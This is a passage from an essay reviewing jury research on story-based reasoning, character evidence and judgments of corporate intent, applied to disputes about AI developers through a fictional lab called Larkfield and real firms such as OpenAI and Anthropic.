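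Hastie and Pennington argue that jurors give more weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and less to the credibility of its sources, than an ideal judge of evidence would. When a chief executive claims good intent, her account of why she founded the company supplies the goal that completes the story. Jurors may accept it for that reason, even though she has a strong interest in being believed.

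### The same evidence in a different order

The interviews and the memory test could not show that stories cause verdicts, because people might decide first and then invent a story to justify the decision. Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easily people could build each story while keeping the evidence the same. They gave an early report of this experiment in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) and published it in full in 1988.

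They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events as they had happened, or in witness order, which followed the original testimony. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. These are the percentages who chose murder:

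| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59 | 78 |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31 | 63 |

A side had a large advantage when only its own evidence was presented as a story, and it lost most of that advantage when its opponent's evidence was too. With about 32 students in each group, chance could easily produce the 15-point gap between 63 and 78 per cent, but would be very unlikely to produce the 47-point gap between 31 and 78. In a later experiment, participants remembered the evidence equally well whether the story was easy or hard to build, so better memory does not explain the advantage.

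Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the others. This fits the theory badly, because students with two good stories to choose from should have been unsure. Pennington and Hastie, who had not predicted the result, took it as a sign that the strength of the competing story matters, but it is equally possible that people feel confident when a case is easy to follow.

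### One judgment at the end or several along the way

How often people are asked for a judgment also affects how they reach it. In *Explaining the Evidence* (1992), Pennington and Hastie asked some participants for a single judgment at the end of a case and others for a judgment after each block of evidence. Those who judged once followed the story model. Those who judged repeatedly kept something like a running total, adjusting an initial opinion up or down with each block. Completeness had more influence in conditions that encouraged people to build a story.

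Asking lay people only once, at the end, whether a developer's leaders acted in good faith therefore encourages them to build a story. A citizens' panel could instead record its view after each session, for example after hearing about the company's promises, then its conduct, then who can overrule its executives. Each topic would then have its own effect on the overall judgment, including topics that a good story could leave out.

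Panel members who keep a running total can also go wrong, because they weigh connected facts separately. A panel member might trust OpenAI more after learning that its nonprofit parent could replace the company's directors, then slightly less after learning that the two boards overlapped. But the overlap removes most of the reassurance, so they need to judge the two facts together.

Written questions at the end of a trial may not have the same effect as judgments made during it. In US civil cases, a judge can ask the jury to answer a list of specific questions instead of just saying who wins. By the time they answer, jurors may already have a story and base every answer on it. In the 1992 experiments, the participants who kept a running total made their judgments as the evidence came in.

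### Ten facts and two stories

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional nonprofit AI lab, moves most of its work into a new for-profit company, and everyone agrees on ten facts about the change. A critic could arrange those facts into a story of betrayal, while Larkfield's lawyers could arrange them into a story of necessity.

| Fact | Betrayal story | Necessity story |
|---|---|---|
| The founders promised that nobody would get rich from the work | A vow they will break | An honest hope from before they knew the costs |
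| Donors paid a third of what they had pledged | Absent | The start of the trouble |
| Computing costs rose tenfold in three years | Absent | The reason donations could not be enough |
| A rival hired a fifth of the researchers | Absent | The threat that forces a decision |
| The chief executive complained privately that the charity would never pay well | The real motive | Absent |
| Two directors who opposed the change lost their seats | The removal of the last honest people | Absent |
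| The new company sold shares to investors | The betrayal | The rescue |
| The executives received shares | Their reward | Absent |
| The charity can appoint and remove the company's directors | Absent | A sign that the mission survives |
| No outside body has to approve a new model before release | Absent | Absent |

The betrayal story uses five of the facts and the necessity story six, so they barely differ in coverage. Both are internally consistent. Their plausibility will depend on the juror, since someone who has watched a charity close for lack of money may find the necessity story more natural than someone whose employer has broken a promise. According to the story model, jurors should be confident if they have built only one of these stories and unsure if they keep both in mind.

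Larkfield may also have needed the money while its executives wanted some of it for themselves. That account covers nine facts, but it has no single motive and neither side's lawyers have much reason to offer it. Some jurors would probably not think of it. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) found that people range from those who select evidence to build a single story, without acknowledging anything that conflicts with it, to those who build several stories and test them against the evidence and each other. The single-story reasoners tended to choose more extreme verdicts and be very certain of them, so a juror's certainty about a motive is a poor guide to how carefully the juror has considered it.

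Neither story mentions the rule about releasing models, because both explain why things changed and the rule stayed the same. The rule still matters because, without an outside check, the public depends more on the executives' motives, whichever story is true.

### Rivals and critics of the story model

Some researchers model jurors' judgments as calculations. In Bayesian models, jurors update a probability with each piece of evidence, as in the earlier likelihood-ratio calculations. In simpler "weight and add" models, they give each item a value and combine the values. Hastie and Pennington accept that such formulas can describe the overall pattern of judgments, but say they reveal little about how jurors understand evidence or assess witnesses. In the 1992 experiments, neither type of formula described the judgments of people who judged only once, at the end.

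This does not contradict Walker and his co-authors, who found that probability theory fits judgments about a single essay. Participants in the experiments they modelled had little more than one essay to interpret. A juror may hear hundreds of statements whose meanings depend on one another, which would make the calculation far harder. Probability theory can also remain the standard for good judgment even where it does not describe how people judge.

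*Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) describes another alternative from legal scholars. Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen hold that jurors compare the two sides' explanations instead of estimating the probability of each thing the law requires. This is close to the story model and has the same danger, that the better of two explanations may still be a poor one.

Griffin's example is the trial of Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of murdering his wife, Julie. Ten days before she died of poisoning, Julie gave a neighbour a sealed letter for the police. In it she wrote that she would never kill herself and that Mark should be the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said she wrote it out of fear. The defence said that she was in despair over Mark's affair and had killed herself in a way that would frame him. The affair also fitted both stories,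 as a motive for murder or a reason for suicide. One juror called the letter a "clear road map" to conviction.

Griffin accepts that the prosecution's story may have been the most plausible one, but asks whether it was proved beyond reasonable doubt. She thinks that familiar stories can override doubts that have a stronger basis in the evidence, and that jurors fill gaps with intuition and sometimes emotion. She also doubts that jurors can obey an instruction to disregard something they have heard, because it has already changed how they understand everything else. She proposes that judges explain why they exclude evidence and frame the issues before jurors hear anything prejudicial.

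But she does not want to ban stories, which she thinks would be unworkable. She also regards the story model as incomplete, because jurors use logic as well as narrative, and cross-examination and closing arguments appeal to both. Court procedure can therefore encourage more analysis.

### From mock jurors to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from mock juries, in which volunteers judge a simulated case. In the evidence-order experiment, students heard 100 sentences on tape and chose between two verdicts without discussing the case. Jensen's trial, by contrast, lasted six weeks, and his jury deliberated for 32 hours. The students' verdicts also had no consequences for a defendant, and students are younger and more educated than most jurors.

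Hastie and Pennington also noted that they had worked mainly on criminal cases and had not studied trials that provoke strong emotions or involve politics. A few of their mock jurors did not go through all the steps in the model. A lawsuit between famous technology executives is a civil case in which many jurors will already have opinions about the parties. Bornstein and Greene report that jurors tend to look for information that supports their initial preference and to scrutinise whatever contradicts it. The first story a juror finds attractive may therefore matter even more in such a trial than in the experiments.

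In about 90 per cent of trials, the verdict is the one most jurors favoured when deliberation began. The stories that individual jurors have built by then therefore matter a great deal, which makes the missing group discussion a less serious gap than it seems.

Research on real trials is more reassuring about jurors. Bornstein and Greene conclude that evidence influences verdicts more than anything else, and that judges agree with juries in roughly 75 to 80 per cent of cases. Agreement does not prove that both are right, since judges may make the same mistakes. When Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges working on two of their cases, the judges built stories too, but spent much more time than jurors on witnesses' credibility.

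The effect of evidence order is also likely to be smaller in court than the gap between conviction rates of 31 and 78 per cent suggests. That gap appeared when only one side presented its evidence in story order. The conviction rate was 59 per cent when both sides did and 63 per cent when neither did. Two companies that can afford excellent lawyers will usually both tell good stories. The larger effect is more of a concern when only one side has told its story well, as when a legislator has heard from a developer but not from its critics.

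## Does evidence of good or bad character change a verdict?

Jurors building a story about someone's motive want to know what kind of person they are judging. Character evidence would help them. It is testimony about a person's general traits or past acts that a lawyer offers to show how that person probably behaved. US courts restrict it because judges expect jurors to give it too much weight. Researchers have tested that expectation for forty years, with mixed results.

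### What the rules keep out

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a person's character to argue that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. If a man on trial for battery says he acted in self-defence, the prosecutor may not bring up an earlier battery to suggest that he is hot-tempered and probably started this fight too. A criminal defendant may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, but the prosecutor may then offer evidence to rebut it.

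The rule still lets lawyers introduce past acts for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent or knowledge. The judge then usually tells jurors to consider the acts for that purpose only. A lawsuit over why a developer's leaders did something is a dispute about motive, so jurors can hear much of the leaders' history.

*The Arrest Trap*, an article on race and the evidence rules, explains that under Rule 608, once someone has testified, the other side can call people to say that the witness is dishonest. Supporters may vouch for the witness's honesty only after such an attack. A chief executive who testifies therefore opens their honesty to challenge, as Musk and Altman both did in Oakland.

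The Supreme Court gave the main reason for these limits in *Michelson v. United States* (1948), where it accepted that character is relevant but wrote that it is "said to weigh too much with the jury". In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) the Court added that jurors who are unsure of a defendant's guilt may convict anyway because they think a bad person deserves punishment. The concern in *Michelson* is that jurors will misjudge probability. The concern added in *Old Chief* would remain even if they judged it perfectly, so experiments on how much weight jurors give character cannot settle it.

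Rule-makers still share the concern. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a 7–2 vote to make it harder for prosecutors to use past convictions to discredit defendants who testify. The committee had found that many courts were misapplying the existing test and admitting convictions that resembled the current charge or were otherwise inflammatory.

### Praise and attack

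The law assumes that jurors will use praise to judge the defendant and an attack on that praise only to judge the witness who gave it. In *How jurors use and misuse character evidence* (2004), Hunt and Budesheim tested both assumptions in two experiments by showing mock jurors different combinations of praise and attack. Praise did not affect their judgments of guilt. When a prosecutor cross-examined the character witness, jurors judged the defendant more harshly than when nobody mentioned his character. Cross-examination can hurt the defendant because the prosecutor may ask about his past arrests, which jurors might otherwise never hear about.

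The earlier study *Presenting Favorable and Unfavorable Character Evidence to Juries* (Lupfer, Cohen and colleagues, 1986) used civil cases, which are closer to disputes between AI developers. In it, 243 college students in 28 mock juries saw two 15-minute trials. In one, a police officer sued a mechanic for assault. In the other, a student sued a professor who had won a $25,000 prize for research that the student claimed to have originated and mostly carried out. Favourable information about the defendant won him votes regardless of who gave it or when. Unfavourable information had more influence, and the researchers found no reliable way to limit its effect.

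The two studies disagree about whether praise alone helps. This may be because civil jurors choose between two people, so praise for one can tip the comparison, whereas criminal jurors may expect any defendant to find someone to praise him. Both studies suggest that an attack on a client's character hurts the case more than praise helps it.

That asymmetry does not appear in every experiment. Cheung and Lagnado (2023), in *Defendant character influences mock juror judgments of blame, guilt, and punishment*, gave 143 people in the UK a shortened transcript of a real theft trial. Some read that the defendant had helped an elderly woman with her bags and had no convictions. Others read that he had been rude to an elderly woman and had convictions for domestic violence and disorderly conduct. A third group read nothing about his character. Most of the effect of character came from leniency towards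 the good defendant.

The defendant's character affected judgments of guilt and blame most clearly just after participants learned about it, and the effect faded as they read more of the evidence. His character still affected how much they wanted to punish him at the end. It did not change the verdicts, but this was a weak test because 121 of the 143 participants found him guilty, which left little room for character to make a difference.

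### How much weight jurors give a bad past

*Convictions Based on Character* (Cicchini and White, 2018) provides evidence that jurors misuse a defendant's bad past. The study recruited 249 Americans online to read about a man accused of touching a woman sexually, without her consent, after she fell asleep at a party. One group read that both sides agreed that, if anyone had touched her, it was the defendant. The other group read of no such agreement, but learned that he had a three-year-old conviction for a similar offence. They were told to consider the conviction only as evidence of who the culprit was, and not to infer that he was a bad person and therefore guilty.

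In the second group, 48.0 per cent of jurors convicted, compared with 33.1 per cent in the first. If jurors had obeyed, the second group should have convicted no more often than the first, whose evidence of identity was conclusive. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. The second group was also slightly more confident in its verdicts, averaging 7.0 on a ten-point scale against 6.4.

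Cicchini and White chose the instruction most favourable to defendants that they could find, so its failure is informative. But no group read about the conviction without the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction reduced the conviction's effect. In another experiment, reported in Crump's *Does Impeachment by Conviction Create Undue Prejudice?* (2019), the most prominent explanation in participants' answers was that the judge's instruction had made them less sure of what they were doing. Crump thinks this caution may have come partly from the instruction's intended message and partly from confusion.

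Other researchers have compared a bad past with other kinds of evidence. Pearson, Law and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (2018), asked about 600 Americans online to rate the strength of the case against the accused in 33 short crime scenarios. A computer randomly varied the evidence in each scenario, which let the researchers estimate how much each kind added on a 100-point scale:

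| Information | Points added, on average |
|---|---|
| DNA or other physical evidence | About 30 |
| An eyewitness identification | About 20 |
| The accusation and description of the crime alone | About 20 |
| A past conviction for a related crime | About 10 |
| A past conviction for an unrelated crime | About 5 |

Law students, practising lawyers and prosecutors ranked the evidence in much the same way. Pearson and colleagues were surprised that past convictions mattered so little, though the result fits statistical studies of real trials, which have found a moderate effect.

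A moderate effect can still decide a case. On these averages, an accusation with physical evidence and an eyewitness puts a participant at about 70 points. A related conviction raises that to 80, which would change the verdict of someone who convicts at 75. This may be why Cicchini and White found a substantial effect in a case that was one person's word against another's. No test like DNA exists for motive, so character may matter more in arguments about what an executive intended than in most criminal trials.

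Sevier (2019), in *Legitimizing Character Evidence*, also found that jurors gave a defendant's bad past significantly less weight than most other evidence. His three experiments, with more than 1,200 participants, tested propensity evidence, which is evidence that someone tends to behave in a certain way. Participants also paid attention to its quality, including how often the defendant had behaved that way, over how long, and how closely the earlier acts resembled the alleged one. They thought trials that allowed such evidence were fairer, and Sevier argues that policymakers should consider lifting the ban on it.

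### Too much weight compared with what?

To show that jurors give a bad past too much weight, a researcher needs to know how much it deserves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of guilty people accused of an offence have a previous conviction for a similar one, and 10 per cent of innocent people accused of it do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a juror who is 33 per cent sure of guilt should move to about 60 per cent on learning of the conviction. But the police often suspect people because they have records, so many innocent suspects will have convictions too. If 25 per cent of them do, rather than 10 per cent, the juror should move only to about 37 per cent.

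Cicchini and White's experiment shows that jurors used the conviction in a way the judge had forbidden. It does not show that they gave it too much weight, because a similar conviction may be good evidence of guilt. Sevier's finding that jurors weigh character evidence lightly does not rule out overuse, because the evidence may deserve even less weight. In these studies, people used character evidence, and how much they used it depended on the other evidence, but it remains unclear whether they used it too much.

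Keeping details of a defendant's past conviction from jurors can also lead to racial bias. In Macleod (2023), mock jurors who knew that a defendant had a past conviction, but not what it was for, rated a Black defendant as more likely to be guilty than a white one. The difference disappeared when the prosecutor gave more information about the offence. Without that information, the jurors had apparently relied on stereotypes.

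Character evidence can also lead jurors to rely on beliefs that nobody presented in court. Cheung and Lagnado cite the legal scholar Bavli for the idea that jurors combine the official evidence with impressions they already have, and use both to fill gaps in the story. In the trial of a famous technology executive, a vague reference to the executive's "reputation" might lead jurors to fill in the details from the news, so a specific account of what the executive did may be fairer.

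### Good deeds in the same field

A developer accused of a safety failure will want to mention any record of safety work. Whether that helps may depend on how clear the failure is, according to experiments in Effron and Monin's *Letting people off the hook* (2010). Effron describes the experiments in detail in *A Psychological Perspective on the Risks and Benefits of Positive Character Evidence*, published in The Jury Expert.

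In one experiment, Stanford students read a fictional news story about a school principal who had blatantly harassed a waitress. Students who also read that he had worked for years to reduce drug use among his pupils condemned him less. Those who instead read that he had worked for years to reduce sexual harassment called him a hypocrite and dismissed that work as insincere. When the principal's offence involved drugs, the pattern reversed, so the result did not depend on which cause students thought nobler.

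In a second experiment, a white manager had promoted five white employees and passed over two black ones, but said that the five were better at their jobs. Participants who read that he had previously fought racial discrimination were less likely to believe that he had discriminated. In another version, reporters had found emails in which he wrote that the black employees' race made them unsuitable for management, and his history of fighting discrimination made him look like a hypocrite.

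| | Good deeds in the same field as the alleged wrong | Good deeds in a different field |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt unclear | People doubt the accusation and condemn the person much less | People believe the accusation as much but condemn the person less |
| Guilt clear | People see a hypocrite and give no credit | People condemn the person less |

Research in a different field casts doubt on the benefit of good deeds. *When Your Life is on the Line, Be a Victim* (Gray and Schein, 2011) describes an experiment about two cooks who nearly killed a customer by ignoring her request for a salad without peanuts. Most participants chose to fire the cook who had founded a charity in college rather than the one with an ordinary past. Gray and Schein attribute this to people seeing do-gooders as especially responsible for their actions. They accept that good deeds can help when it is unclear whether someone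 did wrong.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI lab, has published safety research for years and once held back a powerful model. It then releases another model, which criminals use to shut down a hospital, and patients sue. If the last safety test gave a mixed result and the engineers disagreed about it, jurors might see Larkfield's record as a sign that its leaders made an honest mistake. If the chief executive had written that the model had failed the test but the release could not wait, the same record would make her look like a hypocrite. Both predictions assume that jurors treat a company's history the way Effron and Monin's participants treated a person's, which their experiments did not test.

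The hypocrisy reaction is partly reasonable. Larkfield's research shows that its leaders understood the danger, so they have less excuse for ignoring it. They may also deserve moral condemnation for the hypocrisy itself. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* contrasts two theories of why people object to hypocrites: they send false signals about their morality, or they enjoy undeserved moral benefits. A lab that attracted staff and customers with its safety record could be guilty of both.

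Larkfield's record does not excuse the failure, but it should still count if the question is whether the firm's leaders were ever sincere. In the earlier invented example, sincere firms behaved well under pressure 90 per cent of the time and insincere ones 30 per cent, so a clear failure is seven times as likely from an insincere firm. A juror who began 50 per cent confident in Larkfield's sincerity should fall to about 13 per cent after such a failure. If Larkfield had earlier given up a large contract for safety's sake, and this had raised the juror's confidence to 89 per cent, the failure should lower it only to about 53 per cent.

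### From criminal trials to disputes about motive

Most of these experiments concern people accused of crimes, where the case for excluding character evidence is strongest. Goode (2024) argues that the origins and modern justifications of Rule 404 reflect concern for criminal defendants, and that a blanket ban on character evidence is unjustified in civil cases. The opposing argument is that fairness matters in civil cases too. According to Open Casebook, even the most despicable person should win a civil case if they did not do what the other side alleges.

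Criminal and civil cases also differ in their evidence of bad character. The jurors in Cicchini and White's experiment read the defendant's own statement to the police about an offence that had led to a conviction. In a civil case against a technology executive, the evidence is more likely to be an old promise or a former colleague's complaint whose meaning the two sides dispute. Jurors must first decide whether the earlier act was wrong, and they may base that decision on which story about the executive they prefer.

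When two companies dispute each other's motives, each may attack the other's leaders. If evidence of bad character affects jurors more than evidence of good character, each side has more reason to attack its opponent than to praise itself, and jurors may trust neither. None of these experiments included two famous rivals with equally damaging pasts, so it is hard to predict how jurors would judge them.

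Most participants also decided alone, often within minutes, though Lupfer's students sat in juries. *The Promise and the Pitfalls of Mock Jury Studies* (2025) accepts that researchers struggle to reproduce a trial, but argues that courts should presume that nearly universal psychological processes also operate in the courtroom. That argument is more persuasive about whether people generally draw conclusions from character than about the size of any effect.

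Sevier's participants considered how frequent past acts were and how similar they were to the current accusation. These are also sensible criteria for judging a developer's past. An exaggerated sales forecast is weak evidence that an executive hid a failed safety test, but three earlier tests that she hid from regulators would be much stronger evidence.

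## Are companies' intentions judged differently from people's?

Most participants in the character experiments judged an individual, but disputes about frontier developers usually concern a company, which has no mind and acts through many employees with different motives. People still talk about what a company wanted or knew, and jurors sometimes have to decide whether a company was reckless or meant to deceive.

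### How people see a mind in a company

Entitativity is psychologists' term for how much a group seems like a single thing. A company has more of it than the passengers on a bus because its members work closely together towards a shared goal such as profit. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) reviews evidence that people explain the conduct of such a group much as they explain a person's. They infer the beliefs and intentions that would make sense of what it did in the circumstances, and they do so about as readily for groups as for individuals.

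People do not judge companies exactly as they judge individuals. Rai and Diermeier, as summarised in *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals* (Jago and Pfeffer, 2018), argue that people credit organisations with plans but not with feelings. People therefore get angry at organisations that do wrong but feel little sympathy for those that are wronged. An AI company that complains about a rival's unfair attacks may win less sympathy than an individual would.

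People also seem to judge firms on the two qualities they look for in one another. Chen, Hang and colleagues call these warmth and competence in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*. Warmth, which includes sincerity and trustworthiness, roughly matches benevolence and integrity in Mayer's account of trust, and competence roughly matches ability. Research they cite found that people saw nonprofits as warmer but less competent than for-profit firms. OpenAI, where a nonprofit controls a for-profit company, could give either impression, depending on which half people have in mind.

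### Whose intention counts?

To decide what a company intended, US courts mostly rely on *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. In criminal cases, courts also attribute the employee's state of mind to the company. Diamantis argues that this worked tolerably when a few people ran each company, because their intentions were in effect the company's, but he thinks it fails in large organisations.

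A ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company that ran it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but it escaped conviction for manslaughter because no single employee had been careless enough to be guilty of gross negligence. In another case, a lobbyist employed by Sun-Diamond Growers defrauded the company to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld charges against Sun-Diamond because he might also have meant to help the company, although the judges thought it looked more like a victim.

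Diamantis proposes that jurors treat the company as a single agent and infer its intention from its whole pattern of conduct. They already do this with individual defendants, whose minds nobody can inspect either. Each side would tell a story about the company, and jurors would decide which was more plausible and whether it was plausible enough to convict. They could consider:

- how widespread the wrongdoing was and whether managers took part;
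- whether the company had done similar things before;
- how well its system for preventing misconduct worked;
- whether it disclosed the problem promptly and tried to put it right.

Diamantis regards corporate intention as a useful legal fiction. His proposal concerns criminal law, though he thinks it could also help in civil cases.

At Larkfield, the fictional AI lab, an engineer might hide a failed safety test to meet a deadline. Under *respondeat superior*, a court could treat the concealment as Larkfield's own, even if everyone else would have stopped the release. Jurors following Diamantis would ask whether managers had encouraged the concealment and what they did when they found out. In a different case, five teams might each skip a small check because they believed another team had covered it. No employee would be reckless, so *respondeat superior* might leave Larkfield blameless.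 Jurors who looked at the whole pattern could still find the company reckless.

Most of the items on Diamantis's list are structural evidence or track record, so his approach would bring both into a decision about motive. However, jurors would also have to construct a story with the company as its one main character. A developer may employ safety researchers who are entirely sincere and executives who are not, and "the company wanted money" would hide that division. How much control each group has over releases may matter more than any motive jurors could assign to the company as a whole.

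His proposal also depends on people judging companies and individuals by the same mental process. Even if they do, they may reach different conclusions about the same act depending on whether a company or an individual did it.

### The same act, a harsher judgment

Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, gave 201 students one of two versions of a story. In one, "Mr. Jones" hired five workers to clear debris from a lot, and in the other the "Jones Corporation" hired them. After two weeks, four workers complained of dizziness, and Jones told them to carry on. Three later went to hospital, and all five suffered some permanent lung damage. Inspectors found a highly toxic substance in the debris. The workers sued for $440,000, and a prosecutor charged Jones with criminal negligence. Students gave these average answers, with higher ratings meaning stronger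 agreement:

| | Mr. Jones | Jones Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones was reckless | 2.50 | 3.08 |
| Jones knew beforehand that workers might come to harm | 1.52 | 1.89 |
| Jones is guilty of criminal negligence (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.51 |
| Award for pain and suffering | $82,178 | $170,700 |
| Total award | $151,584 | $247,610 |

More than nine-tenths of the gap in total awards came from pain and suffering, where the students had no bills to guide them. They thought the workers had suffered about equally in both versions. They also thought Mr. Jones regretted the incident more than the corporation did, which fits the idea that people do not think companies have feelings.

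The students' judgments of recklessness predicted their awards much better than their beliefs about the defendant's wealth did. They thought the corporation was more likely to have insurance and less likely to go bankrupt, but those who thought it had more money did not award more. This fits poorly with a common explanation for such results, that jurors make companies pay because companies can afford it.

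MacCoun (1996), in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, tested the role of wealth more directly in two experiments with citizens on jury duty. He described the defendant as a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. In the first experiment, jurors were more likely to find the corporation liable than the wealthy individual, and awarded higher damages against it. They treated the poor and wealthy individuals alike. In the second, they awarded more against a wealthy individual engaged in business than against one engaged in a personal activity. MacCoun suggests that people think commercial activity carries special risks and responsibilities, whoever does it.

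Judging a company more harshly than a person for the same conduct could be reasonable. A company can employ specialists and should foresee more than a man clearing a lot would, so ignoring dizzy workers may be worse when a company does it. But the students may also have assumed the worst of the corporation because they distrusted corporations in general, which Hans and Ermann could not rule out. The students' ratings of business executives' ethics did not predict their verdicts, which is evidence against this explanation. However, conservative students were more lenient than others towards the corporation but not towards Mr. Jones.

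Jago and Pfeffer provide more recent evidence from six experiments. In the first, 735 adults in six countries and 129 American students rated ten kinds of misconduct, such as negligently polluting a stream. Both groups thought the acts more unethical when a business had committed them than when a person had. The difference was modest, at 3.92 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale among the adults and 3.80 versus 3.45 among the students.

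Other experiments in the series suggest two reasons. People assumed that a business had harmed more victims, even when the description specified the scale of the act, such as tipping ten gallons of insecticide into a lake. They also thought businesses were more blameworthy in general, perhaps because businesses seem better able to resist pressure. In the second experiment, participants liked organisations less than people, but this did not explain their harsher judgments.

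Another of the experiments indicates that details about the harm or its cause can narrow the gap. Participants read that either a man called Steve or an organisation called Stuza had used a pesticide that gave some neighbours allergic reactions. With no further details, they rated how unethical the conduct was at 5.30 out of 7 for Stuza and 3.66 for Steve. When they also learned that only two people had suffered, the ratings were 4.36 for Stuza and 3.86 for Steve. When they learned instead that a supplier had sent the wrong pesticide and accepted responsibility, the ratings were 2.32 and 1.85. The differences in these last two cases were small enough to be due to chance.

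Lay people seem to use their beliefs about companies to fill gaps in the evidence, much as jurors use familiar stories to supply a missing motive. A jury that hears how many users a faulty AI model harmed, and what its developer knew at the time, has less need to guess. In California, judges must tell criminal juries to treat a corporation the same way as a natural person. Specific facts about harm and knowledge may do more than this instruction to get juries to treat the two alike.

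Broken promises may be an exception to the harsher standard. Jago and Pfeffer cite experiments by Haran in which people saw a contract as more like a moral promise when an individual had signed it than when an organisation had. He argued that people would regard an individual's breach as a moral wrong but might accept a company's as a business decision. If so, "OpenAI abandoned its promise" may sound less shocking than "Altman abandoned his promise", even when both describe the same decision.

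### When a company answers for someone else

In the Jones story, the corporation itself ignored the workers' complaints. A company can also be liable for an employee's mistake when it did nothing wrong itself, and jurors may then be more lenient towards the company than towards the employee. Sevier tested this in *Vicarious Windfalls* (2017) with a fictional lawsuit over chemicals in a town's drinking water. A power plant manager had knocked over a canister that rolled into a stream. Some participants heard a case against the manager and others a case against his employer. Sevier told the second group to ignore any negligence by the company itself and assume that it could be liable for the manager's negligence.

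Mock jurors rated Brown's liability at 5.08 on a seven-point scale, while a separate group rated Acme's at 4.31. The two groups should have reached the same result, because Acme was legally responsible for any negligence by Brown. Sevier asked other participants to predict a jury's decision. They expected Acme to fare slightly worse than Brown, though on this scale chance could explain the difference.

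The second experiment varied the harm and asked 201 people how large the punitive damages should be. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are paid on top of compensation. When the residents had stomach aches, the average ratings were 3.78 against Brown and 3.35 against Acme, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had cancer, the ratings were 5.00 and 3.48. Sevier's third experiment found that people who had owned a business or hired staff responded like everyone else, but it used the same participants as the second, so it does not independently confirm the main result.

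Sevier argues that an abstract company feels more distant than a named man, and that people blame distant actors less. His data support this explanation less firmly than they support the difference in verdicts. In his account of the first experiment, jurors who felt further from the defendant judged it more culpable, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

These results can be reconciled with the harsher standard for companies, because people seem to be stricter with a company when they think the company itself acted than when they think an employee acted and the company only has to pay. Jago and Pfeffer found a similar pattern when they asked 176 college students about five incidents at local businesses, such as a machine left running that started a fire. When students read that the business was at fault, 77.5 per cent of responses supported a petition to fine it, compared with 65.9 per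 cent when they read that an employee was at fault.

A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model therefore has reason to describe the failure as one engineer's mistake. The best answer is structural evidence that the company's own decisions contributed, for example that nobody had to check the engineer's work, or that managers rewarded speed and ignored earlier warnings. Jurors who hear only about the engineer may never consider those decisions.

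### Do good works protect a firm?

A company's good deeds may also affect how people judge its wrongdoing. In *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong and Liskovich (2015) studied penalties under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. More socially responsible firms received fines about $2 million lower. These firms had not paid different kinds of bribes or cooperated more with investigators, the factors that should have determined the penalty. They conclude that prosecutors were influenced by a halo effect, in which a good impression on one matter leads people to judge an unrelated one more favorably.

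The prosecutors were professionals with access to the evidence, so expertise does not seem to remove the effect. But Hong and Liskovich observed real cases instead of running an experiment, so responsible firms may have differed in some unmeasured way, such as having better lawyers. The study also provides no direct evidence about jurors, who might be more susceptible to a good reputation or more suspicious of it.

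In an experiment on corporate pollution, mock jurors awarded lower punitive damages against a firm whose website described its plans to control pollution. Jurors' trust in the firm's managers helped to explain the reduction, and its size depended on how environmentally sensitive the firm's industry was. Liberal jurors awarded more than conservative ones.

This result is more troubling than the lower bribery fines, because a plan takes much less effort than a record of good works. Almost any polluter facing a lawsuit could publish a plan. Unless outsiders can enforce its commitments, it is weak evidence of why the firm polluted. An AI developer could similarly publish a new safety policy after an accident. Jurors should give that policy more weight if it lets somebody outside the company stop the next release.

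A record of good works can also make a company look hypocritical. Chen and colleagues define corporate hypocrisy as people's inference that a firm never cared about its good works and used them to claim moral credit it did not deserve. By this definition, a firm that fails to meet its own standards because it lacks the skill or money is inconsistent but not hypocritical.

In experiments with members of the public, a strong record of good works made a firm seem warmer and its motives more genuine, so people perceived less hypocrisy after it did wrong. They perceived more hypocrisy when the good works and the wrong were in the same field than when they were in different fields. This overlap could reduce the benefit of a good record without making it worse than having no record.

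Chen and colleagues describe mixed findings from earlier research. Wagner and co-authors found that people saw more hypocrisy when a firm's good works came before its wrongdoing than when they came after it. Shim and Yang found that a firm's history made no difference. Janney and Gove found that share prices tended to fall further when the good works and the wrongdoing concerned the same issue. Investors may have been reacting to lost sales or expected lawsuits, so a fall in share price is not a direct measure of moral judgment.

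The findings about firms broadly resemble Effron and Monin's findings about individuals, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether the clarity of the firm's guilt matters.

### A reputation for safety and a famous founder

Anthropic's reputation rests largely on safety, and its most serious failures would also be safety failures. Its safety record would probably help it more in a dispute over unpaid tax than in one over a dangerous model. As with Larkfield's safety research, that record might earn Anthropic the benefit of the doubt if the cause of an accident was unclear, but could make it look hypocritical if managers had knowingly skipped a promised test.

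Jurors might also assume that a safety company foresaw the danger, as Hans and Ermann's students tended to do with the Jones Corporation. Anthropic has published many warnings about what advanced AI could do, but knowing about a general danger is different from knowing that a particular model was unsafe.

Chen's distinction between inability and insincerity is useful for judging a company's failures. If Anthropic failed after running every test it had promised, the failure would be evidence about its ability, or about the wisdom of building very powerful systems at all. If it had dropped a test to save time, the failure would point to its motives instead. A juror or legislator can often tell which happened by comparing the company's published commitments with its records.

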